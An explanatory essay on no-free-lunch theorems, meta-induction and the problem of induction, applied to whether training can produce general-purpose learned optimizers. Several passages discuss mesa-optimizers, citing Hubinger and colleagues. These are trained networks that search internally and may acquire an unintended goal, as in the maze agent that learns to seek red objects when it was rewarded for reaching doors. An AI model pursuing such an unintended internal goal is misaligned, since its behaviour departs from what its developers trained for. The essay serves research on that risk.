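# No-free-lunch theorems, meta-induction and the possibility of general-purpose learned optimizers

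## The question: can one optimizer work well on almost any problem?

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about methods of learning and search. David Wolpert published the first of them for machine learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, extended them to search in 1997. As Wolpert summarizes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a search that picks its next point at random does as well on average as any other. Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) develops a separate group of results, called meta-induction, that seems at first to conflict with this. In any possible world, a predictor that weights the available forecasting methods by their track record will eventually do nearly as well as the best of them. Both sets of results bear on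 whether training can turn a neural network into an optimizer that works across a wide range of problems, and on what goal such an optimizer would have.

The theorems seem to conflict with everyday experience. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, lists some jobs an acquaintance did over a couple of years in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). The man found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbors' complaints at a party, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. He did most of these only once, and did them decently. Other people plan trips and prove theorems with the same kind of brain. If no method beats any other on average, how can one kind of brain do so many different things?

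In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about a version of this puzzle, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued that human intelligence only looks general to humans. He said that people are bad at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that no free lunch forces any finite system to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain approximates a Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun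 co-wrote, answered that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about which problems should count. The theorems give every possible function the same weight, and almost all of those functions are patternless tables that can't be described much more briefly than by writing them out in full. A brain can fail on nearly all of them and still handle nearly every problem people have ever given it. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), how much the theorem matters in practice depends on which problems the real world contains and how well a learner's built-in preferences fit them. Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a learner that spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks has next to none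 for each. That is a reasonable argument for specialization, but it differs from the theorem, which would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy.

The no-free-lunch theorems come close to settling the question if "almost any problem" means almost any function that a mathematician could write down, but they settle much less if it means almost any problem that people or machines actually encounter.

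### One small example

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate all the basic terms with a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown rule assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a number from the same range. A learner has seen that the rule sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it sends 0.

The unknown rule is the **target function**. In a search problem, the target function is the one whose best point one wants to find, such as the function that gives the length of each route a delivery driver could take. The three cases already seen are the **training data**, and the other sixteen inputs can supply **test data**. A learner that memorizes its three cases makes no errors on them but has no information about the rest. To separate recall from generalization, Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems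 for Meta-induction*, therefore measures **off-training-set error**, the error on inputs that were not in the training data.

A **loss** function measures how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose the true value at 0 is 0 and the learner guesses 9. A loss that only counts mistakes is 1 here, and a loss that squares the distance is 81. The choice of loss matters because the theorems hold for a broad range of loss functions but not for all.

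A **prior** is the set of weights that a learner gives to the candidate target functions before it sees any data. Of the $19^{19}$ candidates here, $19^{16}$, about 288 quintillion, agree with the three observations. They split evenly by their value at 0, with $19^{15}$ sending 0 to 0, another $19^{15}$ sending 0 to 1, and so on up to 18. A learner that began with a uniform prior, the same weight on every function, therefore gives each possible answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. Even after seeing eighteen of the nineteen values, it would still give each possible answer for the last one a probability of 1/19.

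Most people guess 0 anyway, because the function $f_1(x) = x$ fits the data. So does

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the two functions agree on everything the learner has seen. At 0 the second gives 9. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these functions to the other is its **inductive bias**. The classic definition comes from a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes: a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training data. The word carries no suggestion of prejudice. A prior is one way to write such a bias down, though a learner can have a bias that nobody has written down at all.

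The obvious defense of $f_1$ is that it is simpler, but the size of its function class does not establish this. Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, since a large class will contain something that fits the training data by luck. The straight lines (mod 19) form a class of only 361 functions, which includes $f_1$. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361, the functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. This second class feels rigged, and they admit to having built it after looking at the data. Formally, though, the two classes are in the same position, since each does well if the truth is the function it contains and badly if the truth is the other one. A preference for low-degree polynomials can also fail on simple functions. It handles disastrously a function that rounds each number down to a multiple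 of ten, although that function is easy to describe.

### Hume's problem of induction

The demand for a reason to prefer $f_1$ is much older than machine learning. David Hume raised it in 1739 about any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Bread has always nourished people, so we expect the next loaf to do so. Logic alone cannot justify this expectation, because a loaf that fails to nourish involves no contradiction. The past success of such inferences cannot justify it either, because concluding that they will keep working is another inference of the same kind and so assumes what is in question.

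The circularity is more troubling because the same kind of argument can be used to defend methods that aren't sensible. Schurz repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's observation that counter-induction, the policy of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far, can be justified in the same way. Counter-induction has failed in the past, and by its own rule, what has failed so far will succeed from now on, so one should trust it.

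Some philosophers accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. Henderson explains their distinction in an earlier version of *The Problem of Induction*. An argument is premise-circular if its premises include its conclusion. It is only rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Deductive logic seems to need rule-circular arguments too, since nobody can justify its basic rules without using them. David Papineau, who defends this view, concedes that the argument will persuade neither a skeptic nor a counter-inductivist, and regards it as "not supposed to do very much". It checks that people who already trust induction hold consistent beliefs. That seems right, but the learner needs to choose between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a consistency check cannot help with that.

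Assuming that the future resembles the past would not be enough either. Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which describes things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so one could predict that the first emerald examined afterwards will be green, or that it will be grue and therefore blue. Both predictions extend a past regularity, just as $f_1$ and $f_2$ do. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a good record on earlier problems also cannot be the ultimate ground for an inductive bias, because working out from past problems which bias will suit the next one is itself a learning problem.

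### What "learned optimizer" means

A learned optimizer is any optimizer produced by training rather than written by a programmer. The term covers such different things that evidence about one may not apply to another.

One kind of learned optimizer is a trained update rule. Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) in whatever direction reduces the loss. People wrote that procedure, but one can instead train another system to tune the updates or produce them. The result is an optimizer because its designers trained it to optimize. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this meta-optimization and set it aside.

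A model can learn from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. If someone gives a language model the pairs 4 and 4, 8 and 8, and 11 and 11, then asks what goes with 0, the model picks up the pattern from the examples within a single run. Daniel Murfet, commenting on Wentworth's essay, pointed to preliminary evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do something like Bayesian inference on such examples. They would then behave as if they held a prior over possible rules and updated it with each pair. Murfet put only "some probability" on this. Even if it is true, updating a prior need not involve comparing candidate actions and choosing the best.

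The optimizers that matter most for safety are models that search internally. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter settings and scores them by their loss. It is called the **base optimizer** because it produces the model. A trained network would also qualify if, for example, it predicted the outcomes of several plans and picked the one with the best predicted outcome. Such a network is an **internal optimizer**, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

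Whether a system meets this definition depends on what happens inside it, not just on its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, because its designer already did that. Similarly, an optimizer can produce an excellent image classifier that is not itself an optimizer. They concede in a footnote that they do not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal, which is their ultimate concern. A network without anything recognizable as search might still push steadily toward a bad outcome.

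The 2019 definition does not require breadth. A network with a single fixed objective and a search procedure that works only in mazes would satisfy it. Wentworth adds breadth by defining **general-purpose search** as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. A route finder illustrates this within a narrow domain, since it can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento.

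Wentworth asks only that such a process solve a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. Solving every problem, or even every problem with a short description, would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Restricting the environment helps because one method can then serve many goals. Someone with a crowded calendar who needs groceries, for example, will look for a free hour first and pick a shop afterward, and the same method works for meetings, workouts and trips to the movies. It depends on time being scarce in that environment and hardly at all on the goal. Generality across many goals in one environment is a much weaker requirement than success across all target functions, and a planner could meet the first while failing completely at the second.

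The definition may be too loose in another way. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that it seems to cover the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes a problem and returns the best answer without weighing alternatives. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for processes that evaluate proposals, which is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. So a system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. A trained network that compares candidate plans, and can do so for a wide range of goals, satisfies both, and this is the case that raises the safety question.

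### The two questions

Can a general-purpose optimizer exist, given that no method beats any other on average over all problems? If it can, will training produce one with a goal that nobody chose?

The second question arises because programmers specify the base optimizer's objective, while the trained model's internal objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, it may go to the doors, go just as skillfully to the red objects, or simply fail. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" agree on every training maze, as $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree on 4, 8 and 11, so the reward cannot distinguish them, and the inductive bias of the training process determines which one the agent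 learns.

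## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the tie between $f_1$ and $f_2$ to every learner and every search method. The proofs use little more than counting. In the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) calls the result "an almost trivial theorem" and says the hard part is deciding what to make of it.

### The theorem for supervised learning

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) begins with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. There are also $2^7 = 128$ possible prediction rules, because a rule must specify a guess for each of seven possible records of earlier bowls (an empty one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third). Every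 rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. This is true of a rule that predicts more of the same and of a rule that predicts the opposite, which differ only in the histories where they make few or many mistakes.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the corresponding result for supervised learning, where a learner sees examples of inputs with their outputs and must predict the outputs for other inputs. The sets of inputs and outputs are finite. A learning algorithm is any rule that turns a training set into guesses about the rest. Write $f$ for the target function, $m$ for the number of training cases and $C_{\text{OTS}}$ for the off-training-set error. The theorem is that

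$$\sum_f P(C_{\text{OTS}} \mid f, m)$$

has the same value for every learning algorithm. For any level of error, one adds up, over all target functions, the probability that the learner ends at that level, and the total does not depend on the learner. So the learners share more than an average. As with the oatmeal, they have the same number of good, middling and terrible outcomes.

The theorem requires a **homogeneous loss**, meaning that every guess has the same collection of losses as the true value varies over all possible outputs. A loss that only counts mistakes is homogeneous, because with 19 possible outputs, any guess has a loss of 0 for one true value and 1 for the other eighteen. Squared error is not. If the true value is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 18, a guess of 9 has an average squared error of 30 and a guess of 0 has an average of 111, so a learner that always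 answers 9 beats one that always answers 0, even averaged over all functions.

Wolpert (1995) acknowledged that squared loss allows such distinctions before any data are seen. They are a limited exception, because the learner that answers 9 does better by staying near the middle of the range and would do just as well without any training data. Wolpert also showed that, even under such losses, any algorithm is equivalent on average to a randomized version of itself.

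In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz regards homogeneity as arguably too strong a condition and separates out a weaker theorem that requires less of the loss. Probability forecasts show why the weaker theorem might be useful. Suppose a forecaster who gives tasty oatmeal a probability of 0.7 has an error of 0.3 if the bowl is tasty and 0.7 if it is not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that every such forecaster still has an average error of 1/2 over all histories. But a cautious one, who stays close to 0.5, has fewer very good and very bad histories than a bold one.

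### The proof by counting

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of the theorem that one can prove in a few lines. Let there be $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and suppose the learner has seen the target's values at $m$ of the inputs. Each of the $n-m$ unseen inputs could still have any of $k$ values, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. Now pick one unseen input and fix its value. That leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions have that value there. The share is

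$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}} = \frac{1}{k},$$

whichever value one fixed. Any guess at that input is therefore right for exactly $1/k$ of the functions that fit, and the average off-training-set error is $1 - 1/k$.

To extend this result from one training set to all $k^n$ functions, we can group the functions by the values they assign to the $m$ training inputs. All functions in a group produce the same training set, so the learner makes the same guesses for all of them, and its average error within the group is $1 - 1/k$. Since this holds for every group, the average error over all $k^n$ functions is also $1 - 1/k$.

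The same argument yields the full spread of results. A learner with fixed guesses at the $n-m$ unseen inputs gets exactly $j$ of them right for

$$\binom{n-m}{j}(k-1)^{\,n-m-j}$$

of the fitting functions: choose which $j$ inputs it gets right, then give each of the others one of the $k-1$ values it did not guess. The guesses themselves appear nowhere in the formula.

In the 19-number example, any learner makes sixteen guesses. It gets them all right for exactly one of the $19^{16}$ fitting functions and all wrong for about 42% of them. Its average number of correct guesses is $16/19$, less than one. These results are the same whether the learner answers with the straight line $f_1(x) = x$ or the cubic $f_2$.

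Each target on which the line outscores the cubic can be paired with another on which the cubic outscores the line by the same margin. The two functions differ at all sixteen unseen inputs, because 19 is prime and the product $(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is zero (mod 19) only at 4, 8 and 11. The partner of a target that fits the data takes the value of $f_2$ at each unseen input where the target agrees with $f_1$, the value of $f_1$ where the target agrees with $f_2$, and the target's own value everywhere else. The partner also fits the data, and the two learners' scores on it are swapped.

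### Why testing does not escape the theorem

Testing candidates on held-out data can eliminate wrong functions without providing any information about inputs outside the test. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws functions at random from those that fit the rest of the data and keeps one that also passes the test. With one held-out input, each candidate has a 1 in 19 chance of passing. A candidate that passes is right at that input, but its values at the other fifteen are still uniformly random.

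Wolpert applied the theorem to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation holds out part of the training data and selects the algorithm that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation selects the algorithm that predicts it worst. Both procedures are rules for turning training data into guesses, so the theorem implies that they perform equally well on average.

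Wolpert later worked through a case with two simple algorithms and outputs of 0 or 1. One algorithm predicts that every unseen input has whichever output was more common in the training set, and the other predicts whichever was less common. If the target is constant, cross-validation picks the first and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is always wrong. But the two procedures always make opposite guesses, so anti-cross-validation succeeds wherever cross-validation fails. A function that is 1 on every training input and 0 everywhere else reverses the outcome.

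That function looks designed to defeat the learner, and Wolpert concedes that it is hard to produce cases where anti-cross-validation wins. He also finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. He concludes that trust in out-of-sample testing must reflect some implicit prior over target functions, one that is hard to write down and that nobody disputes, so even out-of-sample testing has an inductive bias.

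The theorem also limits what a good test score can establish. Suppose a learner always guesses 1, the function has millions of inputs, and the guess is right on 1,000 inputs drawn at random. If all functions have equal weight, the learner's expected error on the unseen inputs is still 1/2. This is consistent with the fact that, for any fixed target, a random sample of that size will very probably give an error rate close to the true one. Nearly all functions have about as many zeros as ones. Any one of them is very unlikely to produce a sample of 1,000 ones, but there are so many of them that the perfect score is still more likely to come from such a function than from one that is mostly ones. Wolpert therefore denied that a low training error, a large training set and a small class of functions are together enough to make a low off-training-set error probable. One also needs an assumption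 about the targets.

### The theorem for search

In search, the method chooses which points to look at, and it wants a point with a good value. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, define a search algorithm as a rule that takes the points visited so far, with their values, and returns a point it has not yet visited. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of values that it has seen after $m$ looks. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

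$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen, such as the best one so far, therefore has the same average for both.

Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on the number of evaluations, but a direct count also works. Let there be $n$ points and $k$ possible values, and fix some sequence of $m$ values. A deterministic algorithm always starts at the same point, and the values found so far determine each later point, so the sequence fixes all $m$ points the algorithm evaluates. A function produces the sequence exactly when it has those $m$ values at those $m$ points. Its other $n-m$ values are free, so $k^{n-m}$ functions produce the sequence, whatever the algorithm. The result also holds for an algorithm that makes random choices, because it is a mixture of deterministic ones.

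Eight different functions can assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C. Suppose the aim is to find a 1 by checking at most two points. One searcher checks A and then B, and another checks A and then C.

| Values at A, B, C | A, then B | A, then C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | finds a 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | fails |
| 0, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
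| 1, 0, 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |

Each succeeds on six of the eight functions, a probability of 3/4. The same is true of any searcher that doesn't revisit a point. The first point it checks has the value 1 in half of the functions, whichever point it is. If the value is 0, four functions remain, and each unvisited point has the value 1 in two of them. The probability of success is therefore $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4}$.

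The same reasoning applies to larger cases. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all functions, a method that climbs is no better at finding a function's highest point than one that descends. Climbing helps when high points tend to have high neighbors, but in most functions the value at one point carries no information about the value next to it. Toussaint's version of the proof relies on this independence. If the values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution, every search that never revisits a point produces the same random stream of values.

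Wolpert also expresses performance as a sum over functions,

$$P(\phi \mid a, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D(f; a, m),$$

where $\phi$ is a level of performance, $P(f)$ is the probability that $f$ is the problem at hand, and $D$ is the probability that algorithm $a$ reaches $\phi$ on that function. $P(f)$ contains everything about the world and nothing about the algorithm, while $D$ contains everything about the algorithm and nothing about the world. Good performance requires the two to line up, with $D$ large where $P(f)$ is large. Decades of research on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, have presumably produced algorithms that line up with the routes people want to plan.

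Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, prove a related conservation law. They define an algorithm's bias toward a target as its chance of hitting the target on a query minus the chance that a uniformly random query would hit it. For any algorithm, the biases toward all targets of a given size sum to zero. For example, if exactly one of A, B and C is the target, an algorithm that makes one query and always picks A has a bias of $+2/3$ toward A and $-1/3$ toward each of B and C.

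### Averaging over priors

The obvious objection is that the world has regularities, so the distribution over functions, $P(f)$, is not uniform, and it is unclear why the theorems should matter. Wolpert replies by averaging over priors instead of functions.

Suppose a searcher knows that the three-point function is either (0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0), with probability $p$ for the first. Looking at A and then C succeeds with probability $p$, and looking at A and then B succeeds with probability $1-p$. Averaged over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, both plans succeed half the time. A searcher who learns only that $p$ is not 1/2 knows that one plan is better but not which one.

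The general proof has the same shape. Let $\pi$ be a prior over functions, and average uniformly over all possible priors. By symmetry no function comes out ahead, so each receives an average weight of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of functions. An algorithm's expected performance, averaged over all priors, is therefore

$$\int E_\pi(\Phi \mid m, a)\, d\pi = \sum_f E(\Phi \mid f, m, a)\int \pi(f)\, d\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_f E(\Phi \mid f, m, a),$$

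with $\Phi$ for performance and the integral scaled so that the weights of all priors add up to 1. The right-hand side is the uniform average over functions, which the earlier theorem shows to be equal for all algorithms. An algorithm that does better than another on some set of priors must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

This is why Wolpert maintains that calling the real world non-uniform establishes nothing about which algorithm to use unless one specifies the non-uniformity. Wolpert and Macready likewise argue that a problem may well have exploitable structure, but this does not justify any particular algorithm unless someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the choice. The equality does not depend on an exactly uniform prior. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that it also holds for some smaller classes of equally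 likely functions, namely those where shuffling a function's values among the points always gives another member of the class.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are unconvinced by the move to priors, because averaging uniformly over priors is open to the same objection as the original uniform average. They cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, which describes the uniform distribution as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all learners perform equally in such a universe. They think Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof by asking users to justify believing in a favorable prior when he has not justified the uniform one.

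Wolpert answers that the theorems assume nothing about what the universe is like or what anyone should believe, and that the uniform average is only a tool for comparing algorithms. That seems right about the mathematics, but it makes "all algorithms are equivalent" a weaker claim than it sounds, because the equivalence holds for the average and need not hold in any world anyone cares about. The practical point still holds despite the criticism, because a searcher who learns only that $p$ isn't 1/2 cannot choose between B and C, whatever one thinks of uniform priors.

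Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a version of the theorem that does not average over situations. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. For example, when the target is $f_2$, the learner that answers $f_1$ does badly and one that answers $f_2$ does well. This version rules out a universal learner without an inductive bias, but it does not imply that all algorithms are equally good.

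### What the theorems leave out

Off-training-set error excludes the inputs a learner has already seen, so merely remembering them doesn't lower it. Most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training set, and under that measure the learners no longer have the same average error. If test inputs come uniformly from all 19 numbers, a learner that remembers its three cases has an average error of $\frac{16}{19}\cdot\frac{18}{19}$, about 80%, while one that forgets them and guesses has an error of about 95%. Wolpert regards off-training-set error as neither the right nor the wrong measure. Recall and generalization are harder to separate when the data are noisy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that if the same sort of oatmeal is sometimes tasty and sometimes not, a learner still has something to estimate about inputs it has already seen.

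The search theorem likewise ignores repeated queries. A searcher that looks at A twice finds a 1 in only half of the eight functions, and one that picks a point at random each time, with repeats allowed, succeeds with probability 2/3. Both do worse than a searcher that looks at two different points, which succeeds with probability 3/4. Many real algorithms revisit points because they keep no record of the ones they have tried. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, so repeats don't count against an algorithm in their comparison.

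Wolpert and Macready also explicitly exclude running time from their results. An algorithm that needs a year to choose its next point ties with one that needs a microsecond if both find equally good values after the same number of evaluations. Methods such as branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates by reasoning about partial solutions, are excluded too. A route planner that can detect that the first half of a route is already too long uses more information than the lengths of complete routes.

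Finally, two methods with equal averages can differ unequally on individual problems. Suppose method A beats method B by three points on one of four problems and loses by one point on each of the others. Their averages are equal, but choosing A never leaves someone more than one point behind, while choosing B can leave them three points behind. Wolpert and Macready call this a "head-to-head" minimax distinction. They construct two search algorithms, for functions on three points with three possible values, where one beats the other by two on some function and never loses by two on any. The theorems permit such asymmetries because they compare totals computed separately for each method, whereas meta-induction relies on comparing methods on the same problem.

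### Garriga-Alonso's razor

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, turned the theorems into a test for theories of learning called the "No Free Lunch Razor". Any explanation of why a learning method works must name a regularity in the world that the method exploits. An explanation that would apply equally well in a world without regularities must be wrong or incomplete, since no method beats chance there.

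His example of a failure is the claim that deep learning works because neural networks are universal approximators. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, but this is only a fact about what networks can represent. A lookup table with 19 entries can represent $f_1$, $f_2$ and every other function in the 19-number example, so its capacity gives no reason to expect one over another. Other universal approximators, including some kernel methods (which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs), do much worse than neural networks on many practical tasks. So the explanation has to involve which functions a network tends to learn when many would fit, and why those suit the problems people give it.

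Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how they got around the no-free-lunch theorem. Toussaint advises students to "fight back" when a speaker claims to make no assumptions, and concludes that artificial general intelligence cannot exist if "general" means making no assumptions.

Garriga-Alonso also uses the razor to identify problems that nobody can solve as stated. For example, without assumptions about the function that describes human values, no algorithm can take some data about those values and provably extrapolate them correctly in every new setting, or even always recognize when it doesn't know. The same argument applies to image recognition, which machines do well. The argument rules out a guarantee that holds without assumptions, but a learner with a suitable bias might still succeed.

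## Conditions under which the theorems stop applying

Suppose exactly one of the points A, B and C has the value 1, and each is equally likely to be that point. A searcher that checks any two different points finds it with probability 2/3, so all such searchers still perform equally well. If the searcher also knows that A has the value 0, checking B and C always succeeds, while checking A and B succeeds only half the time. Both facts shrink the set of possible functions, but only the fact about A gives a searcher a reason to prefer one point to another.

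### Closure under permutation

A class of functions is **closed under permutation** if shuffling any member's values among the points always produces a member of the class. The functions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a closed class, but removing (1, 0, 0) leaves a class that is not closed, because shuffling either remaining function can produce it. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when every function in the class is equally likely, all search methods that never revisit a point perform equally well on every measure if and only if the class is closed. Igel and Toussaint call this the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004).

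Closure is enough because every searcher produces the same lists of values on a closed class. If a searcher visits every point and lists the values in the order it finds them, two different functions can't give the same list, because the searcher would have visited the same points in the same order and found the same values. A class consisting of all the shufflings of one function has as many functions as there are possible lists, so every searcher produces each list once. Any closed class is a union of such groups, so the result holds for it too. Closure is also necessary. If a class contains a function but lacks one of its shufflings, some visiting order would produce a certain list only on the missing function, while another order produces that list on a member. A measure that scores 1 for this list and 0 for every other gives the two orders different total scores over the class.

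Few classes are closed. Three points and two values allow eight functions, and hence $2^8 - 1 = 255$ non-empty classes. Shuffling never changes how many 1s a function has, and it can turn any function into any other with the same number of 1s. The functions therefore fall into four groups:

| Number of 1s | Functions |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) |
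| 3 | (1, 1, 1) |

A closed class must include or omit each group as a whole, which leaves $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possibilities. For $N$ points and $k$ values, the number of closed classes is

$$2^{\binom{N+k-1}{N}} - 1,$$

out of $2^{k^N} - 1$ in total. With ten points and two values, that is 2,047 classes out of about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$.

The count can't establish that the classes people care about are exceptions to the theorem, because nobody chooses problems by drawing classes at random. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint therefore give a separate argument, which uses the fact that points in most real search spaces have neighbors. If a class contains only non-constant functions whose highest point is never next to their lowest, it isn't closed under shuffling, because shuffling the heights can put those points side by side. A cap on the number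 of local minima (points lower than all their neighbors) has the same effect if shuffling could produce more of them than the cap allows. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), the rarity of closure in realistic settings led many researchers to conclude that the theorems have little consequence for practical search.

All searchers can still tie when some functions are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint prove that this happens exactly when functions that are shufflings of one another have the same probability. For example, (0, 0, 0) could have a probability of 0.9 and all searchers would still tie, as long as the three functions with a single 1 were equally likely and the three with two 1s were equally likely.

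Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions...*, restates this condition in terms of learning. The tie holds exactly when, whatever the searcher has seen, all unvisited points are equally likely to have any given value. The searcher may still learn something. If exactly one of the points A, B and C has a 1, and A turns out to have a 0, the chance of finding the 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 at both B and C, which gives the searcher no reason to prefer either.

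Streeter's example shows how strange this condition is. Someone samples 1,000 points from each of two regions, and the values average 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. If the condition holds, the difference is an extreme coincidence, and the next sample is equally likely to be high in either region. Most people would bet on the region that averaged 0.7.

Search is also very slow when the condition holds. Igel and Toussaint report that if $g$ of the $N$ points are good enough, every method needs $(N+1)/(g+1)$ evaluations on average to find one. With a million candidates and one best answer, that is about 500,000. A method that regularly finds the answer much sooner must be exploiting some structure.

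### Functions with short descriptions

Streeter shows that a limit on description length is enough to break closure. Suppose a class contains the functions from a 32-byte number to one byte that some program of at most $k$ bits can compute. The function that returns the last byte of its input is in the class, because it needs only a very short program. It has about $2^{9.26 \times 10^{77}}$ shufflings, but fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs have at most $k$ bits. Unless $k$ is at least about $9.26 \times 10^{77}$, some shufflings have no program that short, so the class isn't closed.

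That threshold is almost the length of the complete table of values and about a hundredth of the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Any function an engineer can store as a program has a description far shorter than that.

A similar counting argument works for the universal prior, Solomonoff's weighting of computable hypotheses, which favors those with shorter programs. A function with a program of $k$ bits has a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. At most $2^k$ functions can have a probability that high, since probabilities sum to at most 1. The last-byte function has far more than $2^k$ shufflings, so some of them must be less probable than it is.

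Streeter notes that if the theorem fails for a class, it follows only that some search method beats another on some measure of performance. The measure could be as odd as the one that rewards a single list of values, and the better method need not beat random search. Streeter's results remove an obstacle to good general methods but don't provide such a method.

### Continuous domains

The results so far concern finitely many points. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud argued that the theorem fails when the inputs form a continuum, such as all the points in a square. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) describes their example of a two-dimensional "sphere function", whose minimum an efficient algorithm reaches in four steps. This could work if the function is the squared distance to an unknown point plus an unknown constant. Evaluating the function at three points that don't lie on a line determines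 the three unknown numbers, so the fourth evaluation can be at the minimum. But the same method would work on a fine grid with finitely many points, so the example depends more on the function's bowl shape than on continuity.

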